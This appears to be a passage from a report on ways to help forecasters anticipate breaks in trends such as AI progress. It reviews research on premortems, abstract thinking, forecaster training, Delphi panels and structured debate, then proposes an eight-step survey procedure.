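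The car's suggested price was arbitrary, so moving away from it was an improvement. But a recent trend is often the best guide available, and a forecaster who argues only against it will be less accurate whenever it continues. It therefore makes sense to list reasons the trend forecast might be too high and reasons it might be too low.

The list should also be short. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) asked people who knew how a historical conflict had ended to list either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. Those asked for ten struggled and became more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely. A forecaster who struggles to think of a tenth reason for a break might similarly conclude that a break is unlikely.

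In a premortem, people imagine that a plan or forecast has already failed and explain why. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins, 2010) compared the premortem with other ways of critiquing a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and found that it reduced confidence in the plan more than the others did. The experiment did not measure whether the lower confidence was justified. A vivid account of a failed forecast could also make people overestimate the chance of a break, just as a detailed scenario can.

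### A mindset that helps only some forecasters

In an experiment published in *Detecting regime shifts: the role of construal levels on system neglect*, Kirshner (2023) studied whether thinking more abstractly helps people judge if a regime has changed. Psychologists call the degree of abstraction a "construal level". Someone at a high level thinks about why an event matters, while someone at a low level thinks about its details.

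Abstract thinkers overreacted less when signals were noisy and regimes rarely changed, but underreacted more when signals were precise and change was frequent. Telling AI forecasters to ignore daily news and think about the big picture might therefore improve the forecasts of those who treat every benchmark score as a sign of a new era, but worsen the forecasts of those who are late to recognise a real acceleration.

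Most of the other methods probably carry the same risk, because they push forecasts in one direction without showing whether a forecaster reacts too much or too little. Practice with feedback could in principle correct both errors, but it helped only modestly in the urn task.

### Training forecasters

Training has the best record on real forecasts. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reports on four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments funded by the US intelligence community. The organisers randomly chose some forecasters to take a course of about an hour on reference classes, averaging different estimates, updating on news and common biases. In each year, trained forecasters were 6–11% more accurate than untrained ones, measured by the squared error of their probabilities.

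These results cover all questions together, so they don't show whether training helped when a trend broke. Training might even hurt in those cases, because a common lesson of such tournaments is that things usually stay as they are. The AI forecasters in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) used a prompt adapted from Metaculus that included the advice that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This advice is sound for most questions that resolve within months, but it could lead a forecaster to underestimate the probability of a break over several years.

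Scoring forecasters can reinforce anchoring on the recent trend. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (undated) gives the example of a pandemic with a 2% chance each year. There is an 82% chance that no pandemic occurs in ten years, in which case a forecaster who always says 0% will score better than one who correctly says 2%. Even if one pandemic occurs in 50 years, the correct forecaster does only slightly better, with a total squared error of 0.98 against 1.00. An organiser who picks a panel by its past scores may therefore unintentionally select people who ignore rare breaks.

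### Combining the views of a group

In the Delphi method, experts forecast anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to change an answer and harder for senior people to dominate. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Gene Rowe and George Wright, 1999) reviews experiments on the method. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two.

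Those experiments mostly used questions with stable answers. A group that starts out anchored on the same trend can become more confident in it with each round, so agreement is poor evidence of accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters discussed their answers in teams over four months. Hadshar reports that the spread of the superforecasters' dates for "advanced AI" fell by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' dates rose by 35%. There were only nine AI experts, so one or two people could have caused the increase.

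How the organiser combines the final answers also matters. Suppose seven of ten panellists give a speed-up a 5% chance and three give it 60%. The median is 5% and the average is 21.5%. The median protects against careless or extreme answers, but here it also discards the forecasts of three people who may have noticed a break early. The organiser can easily report both figures along with the minority's reasons.

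Structured debate between opponents can show why they disagree, though it may not change many minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The groups disagreed mainly about the long run, so better evidence about the next few years would have done little to reduce their disagreement.

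### Which methods have the most direct support

The ranking below lists tests that involved a change of regime first, then tests of accuracy on real forecasts, then tests that used less closely related tasks or didn't measure accuracy.

| Method | Closest test | Effect on accuracy | Change of regime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Abstract mindset | Judging regime shifts | Better in some conditions, worse in others | Yes |
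| 2. Training | Geopolitical forecasts | 6–11% better | Not tested separately |
| 3. Delphi | Group estimates and forecasts | Usually better | Rarely, if ever |
| 4. Dates and doubling times | Hypothetical epidemic | Better | No |
| 5. Considering the opposite | Valuing a used car | Smaller anchoring effect | No |
| 6. Separate scenarios, past cases | AI models predicting study results | No consistent gain | No |
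| 7. Named causes, structured debate | Small panels on AI | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| 8. Premortem | Judging a plan | Not measured | No |

Asking separately about a break ranks only sixth in the table, but a low rank does not mean that a method fails. It is the only method listed that makes forecasters state how likely they think a break is, so it is still the best starting point for a survey about breaks. An organiser could combine it with the better-tested methods as follows.

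1. Define the outcome, and define a speed-up and a slowdown by numbers, such as a doubling time under three months or over six. Describe all the scenarios, including no change, in about the same detail.
2. Show the latest figure with its date and margin of error, and how often the series has changed pace before.
3. Ask for the chances of a speed-up, a slowdown and no change, which should total 100%, before anyone discusses causes.
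4. Show the long-run trend, the recent trend and a faster one, with their doubling times. Ask for the chance of the outcome in each scenario, and combine the answers with the formula.
5. Ask for the date of a related milestone, with "never" as an option, and send conflicting answers back to the forecaster.
6. Ask for two reasons why the forecast might be too low and two why it might be too high, then let the forecaster revise it.
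7. Share the answers and reasons anonymously, run one more round, and report the average, the median and the spread.
8. Agree which observations would prompt a new forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests, for example, the point at which AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own.

If the panel is large enough, the organiser can also ask a random half of the forecasters only the ordinary question. Scoring both halves later, over many questions and at least a few real breaks, would provide the controlled test that is still missing.
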